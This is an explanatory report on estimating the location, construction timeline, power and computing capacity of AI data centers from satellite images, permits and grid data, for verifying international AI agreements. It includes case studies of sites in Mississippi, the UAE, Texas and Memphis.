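# Monitoring rival AI data centers by satellite and energy footprint

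## What can be seen of an AI program from outside

An AI data center is a building, or a group of neighboring buildings, full of computer chips made for artificial intelligence. Companies and governments build and run AI models there. The biggest sites use as much electricity as a city, and much of their power and cooling equipment is outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. An outsider can therefore learn where another AI program's sites are, roughly how big they are, and sometimes whether they are switched on.

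Governments want to know what can be seen of an AI program from outside because states, above all the United States and China, now compete over AI, and because plans to restrain that rivalry depend on such observation. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international controls on AI, six of which rely on satellites to help find data centers that a party has not disclosed.

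### Electricity in, heat out

A computer chip works by pushing electric charge through billions of tiny switches, and resistance turns the energy into heat. The only other output is faint signals on the network cables, so a data center drawing 10 megawatts (MW, millions of watts) must shed very nearly 10 MW of heat. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, 10 MW is about the load of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

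AI data centers are harder to cool because their chips are packed tightly to exchange data fast. One standard Nvidia cabinet, or rack, is a little over two meters tall, holds 72 AI chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about as much as 100 American homes. A rack in an ordinary data center commonly uses 10 kilowatts. Epoch AI, a research group that publishes data on the AI industry, explains the cooling in its guide *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Liquid runs through metal plates fixed to the chips and passes the heat to a water circuit, which carries it out of the computer rooms. Usually, either a cooling tower then cools the water by letting some of it evaporate, or an air-cooled chiller (in effect a very large refrigerator) blows outside air over its coils. Both machines need open air, and a big site needs rows of them. Epoch therefore thinks the popular comparison with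 the Manhattan Project is misleading, because a project of this size is much harder to keep secret.

### The units

IT power is the electrical power that the computing equipment uses, leaving out cooling and other overhead. The largest known AI data center by this measure, according to Epoch AI, is an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW. (Epoch counts buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and stand less than about 10 km apart.)

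Facility power is the total for the whole site, including cooling, power conversion and lighting. The 96 sites that Epoch covers have a combined 15,100 MW of IT power and 19,600 MW of facility power.

Peak power usage effectiveness (peak PUE) is a facility's power capacity divided by its IT power capacity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes 1.2 for very large companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for all others, unless evidence about a particular site suggests another value. Peak PUE is higher than the industry's ordinary PUE, which averages energy use over a period, because cooling needs the most power on hot summer days. Google's average PUE for 2025 was 1.09.

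Much of a data center's power never reaches an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that in a site built around Nvidia's GB200 servers, each watt for the AI chips requires another 0.53 watts for the rest of the server. Network switches and similar equipment multiply that total by 1.14, and cooling and power losses multiply it again by 1.4, so the site draws 2.44 watts for each watt used by the chips.

Since chips differ in performance, analysts express computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak performance of one H100 chip, which Epoch sets at 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 8-bit numbers, a format common in AI training. Colossus 2, a SpaceXAI site in Memphis, Tennessee, has the most capacity by this measure, about 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, which puts it ahead of New Carlisle.

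AI data centers use this capacity for training and inference, and the same chips can often do either. Training is the computation that builds or changes a model; xAI trained Grok 4 on about 100,000 H100-equivalents. Inference is the computation that runs a finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. Epoch's guide put the speed of leading models at around 100 words a second.

### National technical means

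During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union used observation from outside each other's borders to verify arms treaties. On May 26, 1972, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements in Moscow, one limiting defenses against ballistic missiles and one on offensive weapons. Intensive research had already gone into checking compliance without entering the other side's territory, according to the State Department's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*. Both agreements rely on "national technical means of verification" for this purpose.

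Under Article XII of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), each party uses its own technical means, within international law, to verify the other's compliance. Neither party may interfere with the other's technical means or use "deliberate concealment measures" that impede them, though neither has to change its current construction or overhaul practices.

Washington and Moscow did not write down what "national technical means" covered in 1972. Ulrich, Bidwell and colleagues write in *Public and National Technical Means in the Digital Age* that the omission was intentional and gave the parties some freedom over methods. Everyone took satellite pictures to be a major part of these means. In the AI debate, the term is no longer tied to a treaty and means a state's own ways of watching another state from outside its territory, such as satellites, without the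 other's consent or help. This looser use leaves out half of the 1972 bargain, in which each side also promised not to blind or fool the other's satellites. No such agreement covers AI data centers, so an owner who hides his cooling equipment breaks no treaty.

CORONA, the first American spy-satellite program, began with images that could separate objects 12 meters apart and had improved to 1.5 meters by the time it ended in 1972, according to Pabian (2015), *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology*. Its Keyhole successors did better than 61 centimeters. Analysts used these images to find missile deployments, submarine bases and nuclear test sites. But a CIA journal article that Pabian quotes calls the Soviet nuclear program "an exceptionally hard target", because the Soviets worked to conceal it and the West had few reliable sources on the ground.

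### Who is watching

Intelligence agencies presumably watch AI data centers with the best equipment, but they publish almost nothing about it. Among commercial firms, Airbus, Planet Labs and Vantor sell satellite images, and the analysis company SemiAnalysis sells estimates based partly on such images to clients rather than to the public. Among public researchers, Epoch AI keeps an open database that covered an estimated 46 percent of the world's working AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, though the true share could be anywhere from 30 to 79 percent. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a nonprofit with a long record in nuclear arms control, has published a guide to reading the images, *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

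Only public researchers publish their methods, so anyone outside government has to judge remote monitoring by their results. Government agencies can do at least as well, and possibly better. Ulrich and colleagues, writing about nuclear monitoring, say governments have far greater capacity than outside groups, and Koopmanschap and Barten concede that agencies may be able to find smaller data centers than open research can.

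Outside observers can assess AI programs most reliably in open countries. Epoch uses building and air-quality permits, company statements, aerial photographs and sometimes drone footage, as well as satellite images. Chinese analysts can read Texas permits as easily as Americans can, but an American studying a site in a closed country may have no permits to read and cannot count on being allowed to fly a drone nearby. Estimates may therefore be less accurate for the sites a rival most wants to understand than for American sites.

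### The sensors

Resolution and revisit time determine what a satellite is useful for. Resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers, and revisit time is the time between observations of the same place.

The main free source of images is Sentinel-2, a European satellite program with 10-meter pixels and a pass over most land about every five days. At that resolution, a data hall is a pale block and a chiller is too small to see. Cleared land and new roofs are visible, and Epoch uses the images to date them.

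Paid satellite images have pixels of 30 to 50 centimeters. According to FAS, most of a data center's equipment can be recognized at 50 centimeters or finer, but the small fans on an air-cooled chiller become distinct only at about 30 or finer. The images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Customers can order new images of a chosen site, so the time between images depends on their budget and on cloud cover. Old images are easier to get than new ones, which is one reason FAS finds paid images better suited to tracking construction than daily operation.

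Thermal infrared imagery records the heat that surfaces give off, by day or night. Until recently the public had to rely on the American Landsat satellites, whose 100-meter pixels are too coarse to show a row of chillers. The British company SatVu launched HotSat-2 on March 30, 2026, with a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. SatVu has told DataCentreNews UK that a planned constellation could offer up to 20 revisits a day.

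Radar satellites send out their own microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. The better commercial ones resolve detail well under a meter. They show shapes and metal, but not heat. Published work on data centers has hardly used radar. FAS, for example, mentions it only as a subject for further research.

There are two ways to measure a data center's power use from the grid. A utility's own records would show a high, flat load that barely falls at night, but the utility has to hand them over, and Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines produce much the same curve. Anyone with access to a socket elsewhere on the same grid can instead connect an instrument that logs small changes in voltage or frequency many times a second. It can detect the swings of a very large load but gives only a vague idea of where the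 load is. Power that a data center generates on site may not appear in either measurement.

### From a building to a capability

To judge a rival's AI from a satellite image of a building, analysts have to estimate the building's power, then its activity, computing capacity and use, and finally the AI's capability. Each step adds to the error from earlier steps.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) says that satellite images probably can't distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and that there is some risk of confusing either with other industrial buildings. Epoch is more confident, at least about large modern sites, where heavy cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation appear together. Size probably explains much of the disagreement, since a small data center's cooling equipment may look no different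 from that of a hospital or an office block.

Analysts then estimate power, usually with a cooling model, a formula that converts the type, number and size of visible cooling units into megawatts. Epoch expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. According to FAS, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that power consumption and the type and number of chips were all hard to determine from satellite images. Epoch's results substantially weaken that objection for power capacity, but the chips remain hard to identify and count because satellite images don't show the inside of buildings.

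Those megawatts are the site's capacity, which may be more than it is actually drawing. Even a busy data center averages only 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, and a finished hall may stand empty while its owner waits for chips.

Computing capacity depends on which chips are inside, and the power needed per H100-equivalent varies widely between sites. Colossus 2 has an estimated 946 MW of IT power, or about 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The figure for New Carlisle is nearly 1.3 kilowatts. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the entry for a site in Inner Mongolia that runs Huawei chips, gives 170 MW for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.1 kilowatts each.

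Suppose an analyst estimates a site's IT power at 200 MW and knows nothing about its chips. If the estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4, the true figure lies between 143 and 280 MW. The low figure yields 68,000 H100-equivalents at the Horinger rate, and the high figure yields 329,000 at the Colossus rate, almost five times as many. Both errors will seldom be at their worst together, and knowing who owns the chips narrows the range a good deal, but it is still much wider than the power estimate alone would suggest.

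It is hard to tell from outside who is using a data center and what they are running. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists Google as the owner of the chips at that site, but lists its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, only as a "speculative" user. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent capacity from Oracle, Amazon and others, often on secret terms. On whether chips are used for training or inference, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the pattern of power draw may distinguish AI development from deployment, but an outsider would first have to measure that pattern from a distance. Otherwise, the answer depends on owners declaring their own sites and chips, and on inspectors checking those declarations.

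Capability, what the resulting models can do, is the last step and the one a rival cares about most. Computing capacity limits it only loosely, because better algorithms keep lowering the amount of computation a given ability requires. Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as a reason to tighten any legal threshold over time. A data center can look the same in two photographs taken a year apart, even though the models trained inside it have become far stronger.

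## Finding a site and following its construction

Epoch AI's researchers start their search for a data center with a tip, such as a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or an entry in another database, and use it to narrow the search to a county or town. For instance, they first learned of Amazon's data centers in Mississippi from *The New York Times*. Searching for one site can also reveal others. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, the researchers found Amazon and Microsoft sites they hadn't known about.

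Once they have an area, they search Google Earth and free Sentinel-2 images for freshly cleared land and buildings like ones they already know. If that fails, they use AI tools to search for documents, and often find a permit with a more precise address. Then they buy a sharp image of the spot from an archive or order a new one. Leaving this step until last makes sense because a single recent high-resolution image costs hundreds to several thousand dollars, according to FAS.

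FAS doubts that analysts can find a data center in satellite images without a tip about roughly where to look, because even a very large one may look too generic to pick out. Automated image classifiers might make the tip unnecessary, but researchers learned of every site described below from news or company statements.

### Telling a data center from a warehouse

From above, a data hall is a big box with a flat, pale roof, and so is a warehouse. Epoch tells them apart by the equipment around them, and looks for three features together:

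- Cooling units, which are rectangles with fans on top, on the roof or around the building. The fans sometimes appear as dark holes.
- Backup generators, usually diesel. These are also rectangles in a row beside the building, but they have no fans, and exhaust stacks may stick up from them.
- A substation, where power from the grid is brought to a voltage the site can use. In the United States it is usually an open gray slab with boxes and cables on it.

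Some owners generate their own power to open sooner. Epoch still expects a substation near almost every site, because nearly all eventually connect to the grid.

None of these features is enough by itself. A substation next to a data hall may serve something else, as FAS points out, and some data centers get their power from plants far away. FAS also says that a building is probably a warehouse if only trucks and loading areas are visible around its edges.

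Analysts learned most of these patterns from American sites. In China, substations are often inside plain rectangular buildings, which analysts can recognize by the cables coming out. Substations may also be indoors in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and other hot, dry countries, where the equipment needs protection from the heat. Epoch also describes an enclosure around the backup generators at Huawei's Horinger campus. An analyst who expects to see all three features in the open could easily dismiss such a site.

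American designs vary as well. Amazon's standard building has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space. Meta has put part of Prometheus in weatherproof tents, according to Epoch's notes on the data center, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*.

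### Amazon in Madison County

Epoch's researchers had read that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi. They looked at much of the county in Google Earth, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and zoomed in to find buildings that could be data centers. They then compared a sharper image with an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana, and the buildings matched.

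This work went quickly, but the researchers already knew the owner and the county, and Amazon had built very similar sites before. They would have had a harder time with a company's first site or with a government project of unfamiliar design.

Epoch AI's *Amazon Madison Mega Site* dates the start of land clearing to October 2, 2023. On March 11, 2025, workers were still installing generators and chillers at the first five buildings. Epoch estimates that these buildings were operating by June 23, because their roofs had been finished for five months and the generators had been in place since at least April 10. An image from October 4 confirmed that all five had their full cooling and backup equipment.

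Epoch estimates that the five buildings have 284 MW of IT power and about 214,000 H100-equivalents. It lists the cooling type as unknown and says its estimates come from satellite images, regulatory filings, chip efficiency and third-party reports, without mentioning its cooling model. So the images were enough to find the site and date its construction, but probably not to estimate its power. Epoch lists 228 MW for another Amazon site in the same state, at Ridgeland, and Epoch AI's *Amazon Ridgeland* relies on the same mix of evidence.

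### How much of the world is on the map

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million H100-equivalents in total, or roughly 15 percent of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. By September 2026, the database had grown to 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of delivered capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. By December, it had reached 96 sites and 46 percent.

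The percentage compares the capacity at known sites with an estimate of all the AI chips sold. Since the sales figure doesn't depend on finding any buildings, Epoch can estimate how much capacity its map is missing without knowing where that capacity is. Both numbers are uncertain, though. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from 30 to 79 percent, so the map could be missing anywhere from 21 to 70 percent of the world's capacity.

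Much of the missing capacity may be at visible sites that Epoch has not included. Epoch prioritizes the largest sites and, with some exceptions, leaves out those that opened before 2024. It also says that the many data centers under 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. The ten sites it added between September and December raised the estimate by only two percentage points, as one would expect if most of the largest sites were already included, although growth in the world total would also have limited the increase.

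A government worried about one rival needs the coverage figure for that country, and the global figure of 46 percent is a poor substitute. Most of the sites Epoch tracks are in the United States, even though it accepts smaller sites abroad to balance its coverage. The global figure could therefore reflect nearly complete coverage of the United States and very patchy coverage of China.

### Permits in America, and their absence in China

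American data centers leave many public records. Diesel backup generators pollute the air, so a site that has them normally needs an air-quality permit. Natural gas turbines also require a permit. The permit gives the number of generators and the capacity of each. The application often includes blueprints, the address, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. Local governments typically put these documents online. Epoch also uses tax agreements and grid operators' announcements of new loads.

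Permits are most useful for learning about planned buildings, because they can describe a building before anyone has cleared the land. In June 2026, the last three of the twelve buildings expected at Madison were only a faint outline on the ground, and before that, satellite images would have shown no sign of them.

Plans can change after construction begins. Microsoft paused work on the second phase of its Fairwater data center in Wisconsin in January 2025. An owner may also build more than its permit allows. According to FAS, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis, but photographs from an airplane showed 35 in April 2025. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October 2025 shows 12. Identifying the excess in April required both the permit and the photographs.

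China has much less of this paperwork, at least in public. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) introduce SemiAnalysis's database of Chinese data centers in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*. They say that the biggest tenant doesn't file the annual report American regulators require of listed companies, several of the largest landlords have never been publicly listed, and most primary sources are in Chinese. Published estimates of China's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. They count more than 1,000 facilities with over 24 gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts) of capacity, which makes China's fleet larger than that of Europe, the Middle East and Africa combined.

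Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* covers a 221 MW site in Inner Mongolia. Its timeline cites satellite images, the cooling model, and the availability and efficiency of chips, but no regulatory filings. It names ByteDance, TikTok's owner, only as the possible owner and user of the chips.

Chinese authorities do publish some information. Epoch used a local government announcement to help date one building at Horinger, but the announcement concerned a building that was already finished. An American permit application can reveal a building before it is built, so Chinese analysts often get earlier warning of American expansions than Americans get of Chinese ones.

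### Ajman, image by image

Once analysts have located a site, they can check its owner's claims about it. FAS did this for a data center in Ajman, in the UAE, using free images from Google Earth and Sentinel-2. The builder is Khazna, which FAS describes as the largest data center construction firm in the Middle East and North Africa. Khazna announced a 100,000-square-meter site with 20 data halls of 5 MW each, or 100 MW in total.

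The first image is from May 3, 2024, five months before the announcement. It shows two fenced construction yards, some white storage units and a utility's power station next door, but nothing that suggests a data center.

On October 15, 2024, Khazna said that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before confirms this. It shows the outline of the perimeter and, inside it, a dark line of disturbed ground. A sharper image from November 16 shows that the line was the beginning of a paved road.

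A Khazna press release said on April 21, 2025, that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations and large stretches of bare ground to the east. FAS concludes that the steel could not have been finished by April 21. In images from May 28 and June 10, builders are still covering a black base layer, probably asphalt or a waterproof membrane, with what look like concrete slabs. The thin metal supports do not appear close to complete until August 22, and even then part of the foundation at the eastern end has nothing on it. A Sentinel-2 image from November 13 shows significant progress on the roof.

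FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". If it meant the building's frame, the claim was at least four months early. FAS suggests that the press release was either optimistic or timed to make the project look further along, but the images can't show which.

The schedule slipped too. In October 2024 Khazna said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025 and complete within 15 months, or about January 2026. The April press release moved completion of the "initial project phase" to December 2026, about 26 months after the October announcement. That is within the 18 to 30 months that FAS gives as normal from concept to commissioning. An analyst who assumed a normal construction time instead of using Khazna's first schedule would have come closer to the revised date.

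Before the roof goes on, satellite images of the foundations may show how the rows of racks will be arranged, and FAS thinks analysts could use this to estimate a hall's capacity. Analysts who find the site after the roof is on have to buy archived images from that period, if a satellite took any.

### Late projects in the United States

American companies' schedules have fared little better, at least according to SynMax, which sells satellite analysis to the energy industry. PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines* cites an April 16, 2026 *Financial Times* report of SynMax's finding that almost 40 percent of US data center projects were at risk of falling behind schedule. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026) adds that major projects linked to Microsoft, OpenAI and others were likely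 to miss their dates by more than three months. SynMax looks for milestones such as land clearing and foundation work, then checks them against permits, public statements and interviews.

One of the projects is a ten-building, 1.4 GW campus in Shackelford County, Texas, for Oracle and OpenAI, which was due in the second half of 2026. In images from early April, workers had cleared six plots, and only one showed signs of building. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. At another OpenAI-linked site, in Milam County, Texas, only one building was under construction. OpenAI, Oracle and the developer SB Energy all said their projects were on schedule.

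Both sides could be right about Shackelford, depending on what was due in 2026. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports that the developer, Vantage, promised only the first building for late 2026, and that its roofing was under way. Epoch doesn't expect the whole campus to be finished until the fourth quarter of 2028. In July, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* still showed no IT power online. So the first building could be on time even though most of the 1.4 GW was more than two years away.

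Other estimates of delays are higher. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) cites a report by the data company Sightline Climate, which found that up to half of the world's projects due in 2026 could face delays and that up to 11 GW of the planned capacity showed no signs of construction. The Oxford Smith School and the brokerage Marex also estimate that up to 50 percent of planned AI data centers are behind schedule. But Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, reject the related claim that half of the American capacity due in 2026 will be delayed or canceled. They want analysts to go through every filing instead. They write for SemiAnalysis, which, like SynMax, sells its own data on data centers.

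These percentages depend heavily on which projects an analyst includes and which promised date they use. The findings about individual sites are more reliable, because anyone can buy an image of Shackelford County and count the plots. They also show how much a government could overestimate a rival's computing capacity for the coming year if it just added up company announcements.

### How much warning construction gives

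Large data centers take one to three years to build, but sources measure construction time between different start and end points. Axios gives 12 to 18 months as typical. Among the sites in Epoch's first database, the time from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, and the shortest figure was xAI's own projection for Colossus 2. For China, Everlyn and colleagues report 100 MW in 12 months. Buildings at Horinger have taken about two years from the start of work on the shell to nearly full operation, and Epoch estimates 550 days for a similar Huawei building at Wuhu.

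A schedule much shorter than this is suspect. SynMax (2026) describes a project that was due to come online on June 30, 2026, less than ten months after SynMax first saw land clearing. The first structures took six months to appear, and the shell was still unfinished in late April.

To date the start of construction, Epoch looks for visible land clearing or a permit. Free satellite images are frequent enough that the error can be small if clouds don't block the view. The opening date is harder to determine because the last months of work happen indoors. By default, Epoch estimates that a data center opens 150 days after its roof is completed, which allows time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment still isn't there after 150 days, Epoch waits for evidence of both before counting the data center as open.

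That default is only a rough guide. At Madison, Epoch allowed five months for the first five buildings but expects the next two to take nine months, because Amazon's buildings at New Carlisle took about that long in 2025. So an estimated opening date can easily be months off, even at a site researchers follow closely.

A rival's warning time depends on when it recognizes the site. Madison took almost 21 months from land clearing to its estimated opening, so someone who knew from the start what Amazon was building had well over a year to prepare. But cleared land looks much the same whatever will be built on it, and the equipment that identifies a data center arrives late. Workers at Madison were still installing it about three months before the estimated opening, so an analyst without a tip or a permit might have had only those last few months. An analyst who waited for an image of all five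 buildings fully equipped would have had no warning, because Epoch's confirmation came in October, more than three months after the buildings had probably started running.

Large sites also open in stages, so the owner can begin using the first buildings long before the campus reaches full size. Some growth involves no new construction. FAS notes that smaller data centers can go into existing commercial or industrial buildings, where there may be no cleared land to notice. Replacing old chips with faster ones in a finished hall may also leave the outside unchanged.

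## Estimating a site's power from its cooling and electrical equipment

Once analysts have found a data center, they can estimate its power from the equipment outside. The computers turn electricity into heat, and the cooling equipment has to remove nearly all of it, so the size of that equipment limits how much power the computers can use for long. Owners also have little reason to pay for far more cooling than they need. Analysts can make a second estimate from the substations, gas turbines and backup generators that supply the site's electricity.

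### What the cooling equipment looks like

Cooling towers, which work by evaporation, are the easiest to recognize. They stand in rectangular or square blocks, and each has a few large round fans on top. At Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, the fans are 5.5 meters across, or 11 pixels at 50 centimeters per pixel.

An air-cooled chiller looks like a shipping container with a grid of small fans on top. Those at OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, have 24 fans each.

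A dry cooler works like a car radiator. The hot liquid stays inside sealed pipes and fans blow outside air over them, so no water evaporates. Some dry coolers have fans as big as a cooling tower's, so the two are easy to confuse from directly above, but a cooling tower removes far more heat per fan.

Analysts also have to avoid counting the same heat twice. A water-cooled chiller passes its heat to a cooling tower, which releases it into the air. The Federation of American Scientists says water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, but not at every site. If both are visible, analysts should count only the towers.

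### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI built its cooling model from manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products. Its researchers found that they could predict how much heat a unit can remove from features that an image shows, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space the unit takes up. For air-cooled chillers they use the number of fans, and for cooling towers they have a separate model. Two formulas then turn cooling capacity into power:

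IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The first formula includes a cooling overhead because a site must remove heat from its power supplies and lighting as well as its computers. Epoch says that cooling capacity lies between IT power and facility power, which puts the overhead between 1 and the peak PUE.

Suppose a site has a cooling overhead of 1.2, a peak PUE of 1.4, and 40 chillers that can each remove 3 MW of heat. Together, the chillers can remove 120 MW. Dividing that by the cooling overhead gives 100 MW of IT power, and multiplying the IT power by the peak PUE gives 140 MW of facility power.

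The analyst can count the chillers exactly but has to estimate everything else. Peak PUE varies with the owner and the type of cooling, since air cooling is less efficient than evaporative cooling. An analyst who assumed a PUE of 1.2 at a site where the true value was 1.4 would underestimate facility power by 14 percent. Errors in the estimated capacity of each cooling unit can be much larger.

### Google in Omaha

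Epoch illustrates the cooling model with a building at Omaha that has seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-meter fans. It reports that the model gives 210.5 MW of cooling capacity, and that this almost exactly matches an air permit that lists the towers' water circulation capacity as 144,480 gallons a minute.

Comparing the permit's figure with the model's estimate requires converting water flow into heat. By industry convention, a flow of three gallons per minute equals one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts of heat. The permit's figure therefore converts to 48,160 tons, or 211.7 MW, and the model's estimate is within 1 percent of that.

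The permit's figure of 144,480 gallons a minute covers two buildings. The draft from the Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy (2025) lists 14 cooling towers in Buildings 1 and 2. Each tower has two cells, and each cell can circulate 5,160 gallons a minute. Seven towers would circulate half the total, equal to about 106 MW.

Either the 210.5 MW figure also covers both buildings and the match is excellent, or it covers only one and the model overestimated by a factor of two. The first is much more likely, because Epoch lists 79 MW of IT power for each building, which is consistent with about 105 MW of cooling per building but hardly with 210 MW.

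Even 105 MW is 1.33 times the IT power, more than the peak PUE of 1.2 that Epoch normally assumes for Google. The towers may have spare capacity, or the buildings may have more overhead than Epoch assumes.

The permit is also a limited check because it gives no figure for heat. The conversion from water flow to heat implicitly assumes that water leaves the tower 10 degrees Fahrenheit (5.6 degrees Celsius) cooler than it came in. If the towers cooled it by 12 degrees, the same flow would carry away 20 percent more heat. The comparison therefore shows that the model predicts the nominal size of Google's towers very well, but it is weaker evidence of how much heat they remove on a given day.

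The Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy's public notice lists the permit applicant as Westwood Solutions LLC, so someone searching for Google's name might never have found it.

### Six estimates for Abilene

Stargate Abilene has eight buildings, and Epoch had six figures for the power of each. Some came from direct reports of power capacity, and others from the cooling model or the number of chips. The figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW of facility power. Epoch chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent. If that is right, the highest figure was 29 percent too high and the lowest 5 percent too low.

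Epoch trusts chip-based estimates more than cooling-based ones, but it seldom knows how many chips a site has. When it does, it multiplies the number of chips by the power each one needs, including its share of the server and network equipment. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, Building 1 has room for about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and 103 MW of IT power. Working backward from this gives about 130 kilowatts for each rack of 72 chips, reasonably close to the 140-kilowatt rating that Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on supercomputers, gives for the same kind of rack at another site.

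A later statement from Oracle, which owns the chips, provides another check. On September 10, 2026, Oracle said it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW between them, or an average of 103 MW each. At a peak PUE of 1.4, each building would need 144 MW in total, only 2 percent less than the figure Epoch chose.

However, Crusoe, which developed the site, had already reported 103 MW per building, so Epoch knew the number before Oracle confirmed it. Abilene is good evidence that several kinds of source can agree on a building's power, but weaker evidence that satellite images alone would have been enough to estimate it.

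The substations at Abilene also have about the right capacity. One can carry 200 MW and a newer one 1 GW, for a total of 1.2 GW, and eight buildings at 147 MW each would need 1.18 GW. But before the larger substation was ready, an analyst who treated the smaller one's capacity as the site's limit would have underestimated its power by about a third. The first two buildings would need 294 MW at full load, and gas turbines beside them could have supplied the other 94 MW.

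### Substations and turbines at Colossus 1

Analysts estimating the power of Colossus 1, which xAI built in a former Electrolux factory in Memphis, could start from information published by the local utility. In July 2024, Memphis Light, Gas and Water released a Google Earth image of the site, labeled to show an existing 8 MW substation to the northeast and a planned 150 MW substation to the northwest.

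A third substation later appeared to the southeast. It was about as big as the northwestern one, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. The utility's figures from May 2025 support this estimate. The utility said that xAI was receiving 8 MW from the old substation and 142 MW from the first new one, and that it expected to provide another 150 MW that fall, for a total of 300 MW.

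FAS calls the inference broadly accurate but doubts that images can give exact figures. The method worked only because the utility had labeled a similar substation next door. Without that label, the analyst would have known only that the two substations were about the same size, not how much power either could carry.

Colossus 1 also has gas turbines. In spring 2025, 35 were visible from an airplane, but permits covered only 15, so an estimate based on the utility's figures and the permits would have missed the possible supply from 20 turbines. By May 2026, 12 remained. *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by Cleanview, a company that tracks power projects for data centers, identifies them as a model that generates about 16.5 MW, so together they can supply about 198 MW. With the grid connection, the site has roughly 500 MW.

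That agrees fairly well with other evidence. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates 340 MW of IT power, which would require 476 MW in total at a peak PUE of 1.4. Anthropic, which rents the whole site, said in May 2026 that it was getting more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips.

The cooling model was much less precise here. FAS reports that Epoch's estimates ranged from about 200 to 500 MW and considers this in line with the published 300 MW. But almost any plausible figure would fall within a range that wide, and the 300 MW figure includes only the grid supply.

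Changes to the cooling system may have made the site's power harder to estimate. An image from October 2025 shows both air-cooled chillers and the cooling towers the owner was replacing them with. By February 2026, all the chillers were disconnected or gone. An analyst who added up all the equipment in the October image could have mistaken the replacement for an expansion. Epoch instead cut its estimate from 340 to 268 MW in September, when some chillers had gone and the third substation did not appear to be connected. It restored the 340 MW estimate in November.

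#### What turbines and generators can show

A turbine count is useful only if the analyst can identify the models. The power plant in Southaven, Mississippi, that serves the neighboring Colossus 2 has a permit for permanent turbines of about 16.5, 35 and 50 MW. Mistaking the smallest turbine for the largest would roughly triple its estimated capacity.

Turbine counts at Southaven have also been uncertain. Cleanview says that groups that sued the company in April 2026 believed there were 33 turbines, and that the state regulator then confirmed 46. Cleanview counted 59 in satellite images from mid-May. Scientific American's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* reports that regulators had counted 69 by July, more than double the number the company had previously acknowledged. Some of the increase occurred because the company was still installing turbines that spring. Even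 so, the satellite images gave a more current count than the lawsuit or the company.

Colossus 2 had no grid power in May, so its 59 turbines limited how much power it could use. Cleanview puts their capacity at about 1.3 GW. Multiplying an estimated 946 MW of IT power by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives about the same figure.

Batteries should not be counted in a site's total power supply. Colossus 1 has 119 large Tesla batteries that can deliver about 120 MW, but they only store power that the grid or the site's turbines have already supplied.

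Backup generators can also help estimate a site's power, especially where a permit gives the capacity of each. Owners often install enough to run the whole site at peak power. But Epoch warns that backup capacity is sometimes far below peak power, and that this is increasingly true of the largest AI data centers. For those sites, generator capacity may give only a minimum estimate of peak power.

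### How accurate the cooling model is

Estimates based on manufacturers' specifications can be far off. Epoch says a unit's actual cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on operating conditions. One of those conditions is fan speed, which FAS notes can't be determined from satellite images.

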